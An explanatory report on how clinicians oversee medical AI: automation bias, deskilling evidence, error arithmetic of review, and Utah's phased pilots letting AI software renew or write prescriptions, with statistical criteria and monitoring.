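Even the most experienced radiologists answered incorrectly more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI was fictitious, nobody's care depended on the answers, and the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of tools in clinical use. Doctors may catch more errors with real patients because they take more care, or fewer if the tool has been right for the past month and they have become less alert. The experiments show that clinicians of all levels can be misled, but a hospital can't assume that its own staff would catch the same share of errors.

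The problem also occurs with human advice. In an experiment Sánchez cites, physicians' accuracy fell about equally whether they believed the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. A second doctor's opinion, given in the same way, may therefore be no safer.

### When the AI misses something

A reviewer can also become less watchful when the AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and its researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

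This is compatible with the Swedish mammography trial, in which AI support raised overall sensitivity. A tool can help readers find more cancers while making them less likely to find the ones it misses.

Omissions are also common in advice from language models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. Following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the AI didn't recommend. A reviewer who reads only what the AI wrote would have trouble catching these.

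### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

If review worked well, a doctor with AI would do better than either one alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians diagnosed complex written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. As Sánchez recounts, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not test why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

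Later trials have found that AI does help doctors, but usually not enough for them to match the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial of decisions about treatment and care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinions, but again the teams did not reliably beat the AI.

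Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians, using the specialist-advice cases. Each physician wrote care plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. They averaged only 1.8 exchanges with GPT-5.4 per case and often left out valuable steps it had suggested. If they had added the good suggestions they left out, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the AI's.

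The physicians therefore knew things that were missing from the AI's output, but they were not good at combining their knowledge with it. The study scored written plans against specialists' ratings, so it doesn't show what would have happened to patients.

Rajiva Gupta, a physician, reports in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that an analysis of 52 studies found clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians with language models did not always outperform the models alone.

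These results may underestimate what teams can learn to do. An earlier analysis of 74 studies from medicine and other fields found that, on average, human–AI teams did not outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and attributes this finding partly to experiments designed with too little attention to how people learn. A doctor who finds out each week which of the AI's suggestions were wrong may learn to recognise its typical mistakes, which a participant who sees six cases without feedback can't do.

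There is also good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that pooled diagnoses from several people and several AI models. The mixed groups were the most accurate, because when the AI failed, a person often knew the answer. But the people and the models had diagnosed cases separately, whereas in most hospitals the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and may lose some of the independence that made those groups accurate.

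In most of these studies, doctors produced an answer with AI available, whereas in approval before action they judge a finished draft. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, studied a process closer to approval. A Google AI system interviewed actors playing patients, without giving them medical advice, then drafted a note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician could read the full conversation, edit any part of the draft, and send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

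Across 60 scenarios, the approved decisions were better when the AI had done the interview and draft than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced physicians had done them under the same restrictions. Supervising the AI also took physicians less time than full consultations had in earlier work. But the final plans may have been better only because the physicians started from better drafts. To find out what approval adds, a hospital has to compare the drafts before and after the physician's edits.

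### Does relying on AI weaken clinicians' own skills?

Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a tool, would make reviewers worse over time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites a precedent in aviation, where pilots who moved from flying by hand to monitoring an autopilot in the 1970s and 1980s at first missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skill. Airlines reduced these problems with better design and training.

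The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and their adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres then used the software for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

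The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), equivalent to 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so beginners' mistakes don't explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.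 Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that adjusting for known differences between the patients probably did not remove all of them.

After AI was introduced, colonoscopies done with it had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed the software's help. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

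Two other studies found no decline. One, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
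|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

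Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using it. A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one hospital for three years, with AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, although ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

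Together, the three studies make it doubtful that a few months of AI use harms experienced endoscopists much. They don't cover doctors who train with AI from their first case, and those doctors might never acquire the skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution for deskilling. One inexpensive precaution is to have clinicians do some cases without AI and track how well they do.

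### The arithmetic of review

Review can remove errors, but it can also add them when a clinician changes a correct output. For example, if an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers wrongly change 2 percent of the 950 correct outputs, they add 19 errors.

- If the reviewers catch 60 percent of the AI's errors, 20 of those errors remain. With the 19 new ones, the total is 39, an improvement on 50.
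- If they catch 30 percent, 35 remain and the total is 54. The patients would have had fewer errors with no review at all.

Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds. In this example, reviewers would have to catch 19 of the AI's 50 errors, or 38 percent. In general, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers wrongly change a share *w* of its correct outputs, the break-even catch rate is *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

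Under this formula, as an AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs that they could make wrong. In the table, the rate of wrong changes stays at 2 percent.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors added by reviewers | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 20 | 19.6 | 98% |
| 10 | 19.8 | Impossible |

Reviewers who improve on the results of this year's model could therefore worsen the results of next year's, even if they work in the same way. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* found a similar limit in a simulation. When clinicians relied mostly on their own judgement and were right no more than 70 percent of the time, even a perfect AI could not bring the team's error rate below 10 percent.

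The rate of wrong changes therefore deserves as much attention as the catch rate. Having a second clinician review every change can lower it. With a 60 percent catch rate, reviewers make only 49 changes in 1,000 cases (30 right and 19 wrong), so this takes little time. If the second clinician stopped half of the wrong changes and none of the right ones, total errors would fall from 39 to about 30.

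The example assumes that a reviewer who notices an error also corrects it. In practice, some reviewers will replace one wrong answer with another.

### Why counting errors is not enough

The count gives every error equal weight, but sending a patient a reminder twice is less serious than renewing a drug that could stop her heart. Suppose that 5 of the AI's 50 errors are dangerous and 45 are minor, and that a committee judges one dangerous error to be as bad as 100 minor ones. The table compares no review with review by each of two reviewers, both of whom wrongly change 19 correct outputs.

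| | Dangerous errors left | Minor errors left | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5 | 45 | 50 | 545 |
| Reviewer A | 1 | 53 | 54 | 153 |
| Reviewer B | 6 | 33 | 39 | 633 |

Reviewer A catches 15 of the AI's errors, including four of the five dangerous ones, and adds only minor errors. Reviewer B catches 30 errors, all minor, but makes a dangerous change to a correct output. By total errors, A's review is worse than no review and B's is better. But A's review is better for patients than no review because it reduces the number of dangerous errors from five to one, while B's is worse because it raises the number to six.

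The weight of 100 is arbitrary, and a hospital should check whether its conclusion changes with a weight of 10 or 1,000. With a weight of 10, A still does better than no review (63 compared with 95), and B now does slightly better too (93). Whatever weight it picks, a hospital needs separate catch rates for dangerous and minor errors. Typing mistakes and clumsy wording are easy to spot, so reviewers may have a high overall catch rate and still miss the errors that injure people.

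### Ways to improve review

Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer form their first opinion without its influence, but the evidence that this improves final decisions is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether clinicians saw its answer before or after making their own judgment. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the analysis of 52 studies found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case on to the other. The analysis compared different studies with different tasks, so the order may not be the cause. Judging first also uses up most of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

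One advantage of having clinicians decide before they see the AI's result is that their review can be measured. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. A hospital could do this for a few weeks, or for a random tenth of cases, to learn whether its clinicians tend to defer to the AI too easily or ignore good advice.

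A hospital can plant known errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 46 and 72 percent, which is above the 38 percent needed to break even in the example. If they catch 12 of 20, the range is 39 to 78 percent, which is only just above the break-even rate. At one planted error per 100 real cases, planting 50 would take about 5,000 reviews.

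The planted cases should include omissions and dangerous errors, and the system must keep them from reaching a patient even if the reviewer approves them. Planting some unusual but correct outputs would also show how many the reviewers wrongly change. The method cannot measure errors that nobody thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases.

**Directing attention to uncertain cases.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six written cases, three with planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were significantly higher, by 7.6 percentage points. This is encouraging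 because the warning came from models other than the one that made the mistake. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer may make a physician even less likely to question it.

A hospital could have clinicians review only the cases flagged by a warning signal. Suppose the signal flags 200 of 1,000 cases, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors they see would remove 21. They would also wrongly change about 3 of the 165 correct outputs, leaving 32 errors. If the same reviewers checked everything, 39 errors would remain, and they would have to review five times as many cases. But if the flagged cases were harder and the reviewers wrongly changed 10 percent of the correct outputs, about 45 errors would remain, and reviewing only flagged cases would lose its advantage.

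The other 800 outputs would take effect without a clinician approving them first, so the hospital would need to know how harmful the 15 errors among them were likely to be.

**Limits on workload.** If a clinician needs three minutes to check an AI output properly, 1,000 cases need 50 hours. A hospital that provides 20 hours can have 400 proper checks or 1,000 checks of 72 seconds each. Many hospitals will end up with the shorter checks without choosing them, because the number of cases grows while staffing stays the same. A hospital can prevent this by timing a sample of careful reviews, setting a maximum number per shift, and holding back the AI's output when the queue is full. It can also look for approvals that took only a few seconds, although a slow approval doesn't prove that the clinician checked the case carefully.

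A hospital can give some cases to the AI and others to clinicians, instead of having a clinician check everything the AI does. This makes sense if each is better at different cases and the hospital can tell in advance which are which. The software in the Swedish mammography trial divided cases in this way when it selected which scans needed a second radiologist. Clinicians who handle their cases without seeing an AI's answer also keep their judgment independent and regularly practice unaided.

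If the AI takes all the routine cases, clinicians will see mostly difficult ones. That is tiring, and trainees may not see enough ordinary patients to learn what normal looks like. A hospital could leave a random share of routine cases with clinicians, which would also let it compare their results with the AI's on similar patients.

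## Deciding when clinicians can stop approving every case

A hospital that wants AI to handle routine cases without approval needs a rule for when clinicians can stop approving each one. Utah has published several such rules for companies whose software renews or writes prescriptions. If the results are good enough, these pilots move from requiring approval before the software acts to requiring review afterward, and some end with audits of only a sample of cases.

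### How Utah sets its own rules aside

Utah law normally requires a licensed prescriber. But under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce certain rules against a particular AI product for a limited time. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the field must both sign. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office must audit the company during the agreement and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

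Doctronic, a telehealth company, signed the first of these agreements for prescriptions in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) carries the parties' signatures despite its title. In it, the licensing division makes three main promises:

- It will not treat the software as practising without a licence when it authorises a renewal.
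- It will not enforce parts of the telehealth rules, including the duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.
- It will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as that clinician has no direct contact with the patient.

All other laws still apply, including federal and privacy laws, and injured patients can still sue. Utah cannot waive federal rules, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

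The promise about named prescribers weakens the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's assurance that a physician is accountable for every order. A patient could still sue that physician, but the licensing division has agreed not to act against a physician whose only role was to be named as the prescriber on the software's renewals. Once renewals go out without approval, the physician has one less reason to look closely at what the software is doing.

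### Doctronic's renewal pilot

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Its original list had 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. The list left out injections and controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

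Lisinopril is on the list, so the 62-year-old man from the earlier example could use the service. He would prove his identity online and photograph his pill bottle. The software would check the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It would ask about side effects, allergies, other medicines, changes in his health, and whether he had done the blood tests his treatment requires. He could truthfully answer that he had one last month, but he may not know that his potassium was high, so the renewal might look safer than it is.

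The software escalates a case to a physician if it is complex, if the information conflicts, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has sent it |
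| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford professor Michelle Mello, gives the figure as 250 patients, which matches the signed text. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, though the office still has to approve the move.

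Accounts of phase two conflict more seriously. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Fortune (2026) and Dinsmore's account, cited earlier, all describe physicians checking 10 percent of cases straight after phase one. That would skip the full review of 1,000 patients' renewals that the agreement requires. State officials confirmed the stricter version in April. Their response, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), describes a clinician reviewing phase-two renewals soon after they go out.

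Counting by medication group should produce much more evidence. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if the state uses those as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. But some classes are very broad. The one for inflammation and pain includes loratadine, a mild allergy tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and thin the bones. If most of the 250 prescriptions reviewed in that class were for allergy tablets, the reviews would provide little evidence of how well the software handles prednisone.

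The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it in August 2026, so physicians were approving every renewal. The agreement's first term ended in October. The office had said that continuing would require a new decision, and neither it nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension or a move to phase two.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the rest. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. After a second physician reviewed those cases, 97 percent of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician. Physicians also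 judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | The physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | The physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

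The 97 percent figure is probably too high, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second review could therefore raise the score but never lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, they would probably have questioned a few. The table also shows that the first physician agreed with the AI's decision in 848 of the 1,000 requests, or 85 percent, when escalations are included.

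Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, so readers can't tell how precise the results are. If physicians agreed with 91 of 100 renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 84 to 95 percent, but if they agreed with 910 of 1,000, the range would narrow to 89 to 93 percent.

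The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the licensing board says clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be a good result, but showing it would require two physicians to judge the same cases independently, including those that looked straightforward.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its clinicians as at most minor to moderate risk. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

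The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. When it launched the pilot, it planned to track whether patients got refills on time and took their medicines more reliably, as well as satisfaction and cost (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026)). Most of those measurements come in later phases, so the state will have to decide whether to reduce supervision before it knows how much patients benefit.

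Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but looser settings could approve some of the 193 requests that the software correctly escalated. Results from the cautious version would then be weak evidence about the looser one. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it.

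### The licensing board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state, learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Otherwise, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

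The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds their history or situation has changed. The American College of Physicians wrote in its own letter that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition.

State officials replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. They pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that patients would have to see a physician at regular intervals. They invited the board to examine the concordance and escalation figures and to comment on future proposals.

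The reply deals with phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases. If renewal always requires a clinician's judgement, good results while physicians approve renewals do not justify removing the physician. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised a similar concern in May, warning that phased designs make human review episodic rather than continuous.

The board's case is also incomplete because it compares the software with a careful reassessment that many patients do not get. A fair comparison would use renewals as clinics actually handle them, including late ones. Nobody has yet published that comparison for Doctronic.

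The state has since made several changes:

- It removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.
- It replaced the single threshold of 250 with one for each medication group.
- It set up a joint working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.
- It sought changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

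In October 2026 the state also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report their findings. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, says the office is bringing in more expertise to make sure pilots are done well.

### Should the software see the full medical record?

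Surescripts tells Doctronic's software which drugs a patient has collected. It does not reliably include the test results, diagnoses and hospital letters in the patient's medical record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the company should have to obtain that record before renewing a prescription. The office accepted that a full record supports better decisions, especially for long-term conditions. But it recommended against a strict requirement, for these reasons:

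- Clinicians already renew many prescriptions with little information. Some work through refill requests in a queue, and telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own files.
- A strict requirement could exclude people whom the service is meant to help. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.
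- Doctronic's list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.
- A physician reviews every renewal in phase one.

The office instead proposed that Doctronic ask patients, by their second visit, to share their record or have a free telehealth appointment. If a patient refused, the company would write down the reason and could still renew the prescription.

Comparing the software with ordinary practice is reasonable, since a standard that few clinics meet would keep out tools that improve on current practice. But the comparison with pharmacists is inexact. A pharmacist's emergency refill covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The office conceded that a doctor or pharmacist who meets the patient has information that a text conversation does not provide.

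The claim about laboratory monitoring is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes lisinopril, spironolactone (another drug that can raise potassium) and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Doctors normally monitor all three with blood tests. Later in the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The physician's review stops protecting patients in advance once phase two begins, which is when the missing record would matter most.

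Under this proposal, the man on lisinopril would be safer if he agreed to share his record and it included the other hospital's results. If he declined, the software could renew his prescription without any information about his potassium level.

### Newer pilots with stricter criteria

Nolla Health's software goes further than Doctronic's because it writes new prescriptions. It began treating acne in Utah on 5 October 2026. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in a medical history. The software then scores the acne and chooses among eight drugs that patients apply to the skin, but it cannot prescribe tablets. Hard stops block or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

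HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, the reviews become monthly spot checks. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

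Doctronic's agreement lists concordance among its benchmarks but sets no minimum for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes numerical criteria for Nolla. Two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription in the first phase, and the company can apply to advance only if concordance is at least 95 percent and no hard stops are missed "across hundreds of cases". A first phase of 100 patients seems too small to produce that many cases, unless many of the patients receive several prescriptions.

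August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the software renews long-term medicines for stable adults and also screens these patients for signs of suicidal thinking. At first, prescribers approve refills before they are issued, and only in later phases do they review them afterwards. The company needs written permission before it reduces human oversight.

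### What it means to miss no hard stops

If the software misses 3 percent of the patients whom a hard stop should block, the chance that it catches all of 100 such patients is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So a clean record in 100 cases is compatible, though only just, with a true miss rate of 3 percent. With a clean record in 250 cases, the highest compatible miss rate falls to about 1.2 percent, because 0.988²⁵⁰ is also about 5 percent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this limit once there are more than about 30.

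| Patients whom the hard stop should block, none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The left column includes only patients who should trigger the hard stop. Healthy 30-year-old men with mild acne do not test the pregnancy rule, no matter how many of them use the app. If 4 percent of users are pregnant or breastfeeding, a group of 250 would include about 10 who test that rule. The software could stop all 10 and still have a true miss rate of 26 percent. Finding 100 relevant cases would take about 2,500 users, five times the 500 patients in Nolla's first two phases.

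Each hard stop also needs its own count. A hundred correct refusals of teenagers say nothing about whether the software recognises severe acne.

Reviewers must also be able to detect when the software missed a hard stop. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, nothing in her answers triggers the stop, and a physician who reads the same answers has no reason to object, so the log would show no miss. To find such cases, reviewers need another source of information, such as the patient's medical record or a phone call.

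### What 95 percent concordance means

If the AI and the reviewers agree in 95 of 100 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89 to 98 percent. A system that exactly meets the pass mark may therefore have a true rate noticeably below it.

The pass mark will also misclassify some systems. A system with a true concordance of 93 percent has about a 29 percent chance of reaching 95 or more in 100 cases, while one with a true rate of 96 percent has about a 21 percent chance of falling short. If the weaker system gets three attempts, each with new patients, its chance of passing at least once is about 64 percent. Utah's office says that a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance. To keep weaker systems from passing through repeated attempts, the office would also have to limit how often a company can start a new count.

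The choice of cases matters just as much. Doctronic's first results would fail a 95 percent test if the state measured how often the first physician agreed with recommended renewals (91 percent) or with all decisions (85 percent). They would pass if approval by either of two physicians were enough (97 percent). If the criterion does not specify which figure to use, the state will have to choose one after the results are known.

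High concordance may also reflect easy cases. Suppose 96 of every 100 renewal requests are suitable. Software that approved every request without reading it would reach 96 percent concordance and pass on that measure without catching any unsafe renewals. Nolla's second criterion, no missed hard stops, guards against this for the dangers it lists, if the test includes enough patients with each one.

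Even perfect agreement would not prove that the decisions were right. Suppose 1,000 requests include 20 from patients like the man on lisinopril, whose dangerous test result is missing from what both the software and the physician see. If both approve all 20, those errors count as agreements and raise concordance. Automation bias can raise it further, because physicians who review carelessly miss errors they would have caught and agree with the software more often.

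Disagreement can also mislead, by making the AI look worse than it is. In Doctronic's results, the second physician usually sided with the AI against the first. A reviewer who asks for more information may be right, overcautious, or following a different guideline. Someone has to look at what the disagreement was about and how much harm the AI's choice could have done.

### Criteria a hospital could set

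A hospital can write stronger criteria than Utah's without much more mathematics. For software that renews prescriptions, they might be:

- Physicians who do not work for the vendor judge each case from the full medical record, before they see the AI's decision.
- Wrong approvals and needless escalations have separate limits. A needless escalation usually costs time, while a wrong approval can injure the patient.
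- The whole confidence interval has to lie above the standard. For a standard of 95 percent, agreement in 485 of 500 cases would be enough, since the interval runs from about 95 to 98 percent.
- Testers run 300 made-up cases through each hard stop, and the software must catch them all. That puts the limit on the miss rate for such cases at about 1 percent.
- Drugs with different dangers advance separately, even if they treat the same condition.
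- The count starts again if the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the threshold for escalation.

With made-up cases, a hospital doesn't have to wait for 2,500 patients to find 100 who are pregnant. These cases test whether the rule works when the software has the information it needs, but real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or do not yet know that they are pregnant. A hospital therefore needs evidence from both made-up and real cases, and should count them separately.

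These criteria would make phase one slower and more expensive. Independent physicians have to open the full record and reach their own decision, which might take five minutes, compared with one for a quick approval. At five minutes each, 500 cases would take about 42 hours of physicians' time. That is a modest amount for a tool that will handle tens of thousands of renewals, but a small clinic might have to share the work with other clinics that use the same software in the same way.

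Rare harms would still be hard to find. If one renewal in 500 leads to serious injury, there is a 61 percent chance that a phase of 250 renewals contains no such case. Adding another 1,000 renewals lowers the chance to about 8 percent. This is a good reason for a long second phase in which clinicians review every case afterward, but those extra patients receive their drugs before anyone has checked the decision. Physicians also need to find out what happened to the patients by phoning them or ordering blood tests, as well as rereading the software's notes.

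## Monitoring a tool after it is allowed to act, and withdrawing permission

Once software sends prescription renewals by itself, the hospital no longer gets a record of clinicians' corrections, so it has to find errors in other ways. It also has to be able to withdraw the software's permission to act.

Suppose a health system's software sends 3,000 renewals a month without approval. The hospital could watch six things.

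| Signal | What to count | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Emergency visits and abnormal blood tests in the 30 days after a renewal | Unsafe renewals, or sicker patients |
| Escalation rate | Share of requests the software passes to a clinician | Different patients, or software that has stopped noticing conflicts |
| Overrides | Pharmacists who refuse a prescription; doctors who later reverse one | Errors that someone further along caught |
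| Subgroup performance | The first three signals by age, language and major illness | A failure that the average hides |
| Complaints | Reports from patients, pharmacists and staff | A problem that no other measure covers |
| Version changes | Date of every change to the model, its instructions or its data | A possible cause of any change above |

A falling escalation rate does not necessarily mean that a tool is working better. The software in Utah's first results escalated 28 percent of requests. If a similar tool's rate fell to 15 percent, clinicians would have less work and patients would wait less, but the tool might be renewing prescriptions that it would previously have escalated. Checking for this requires someone to read a sample of the renewals.

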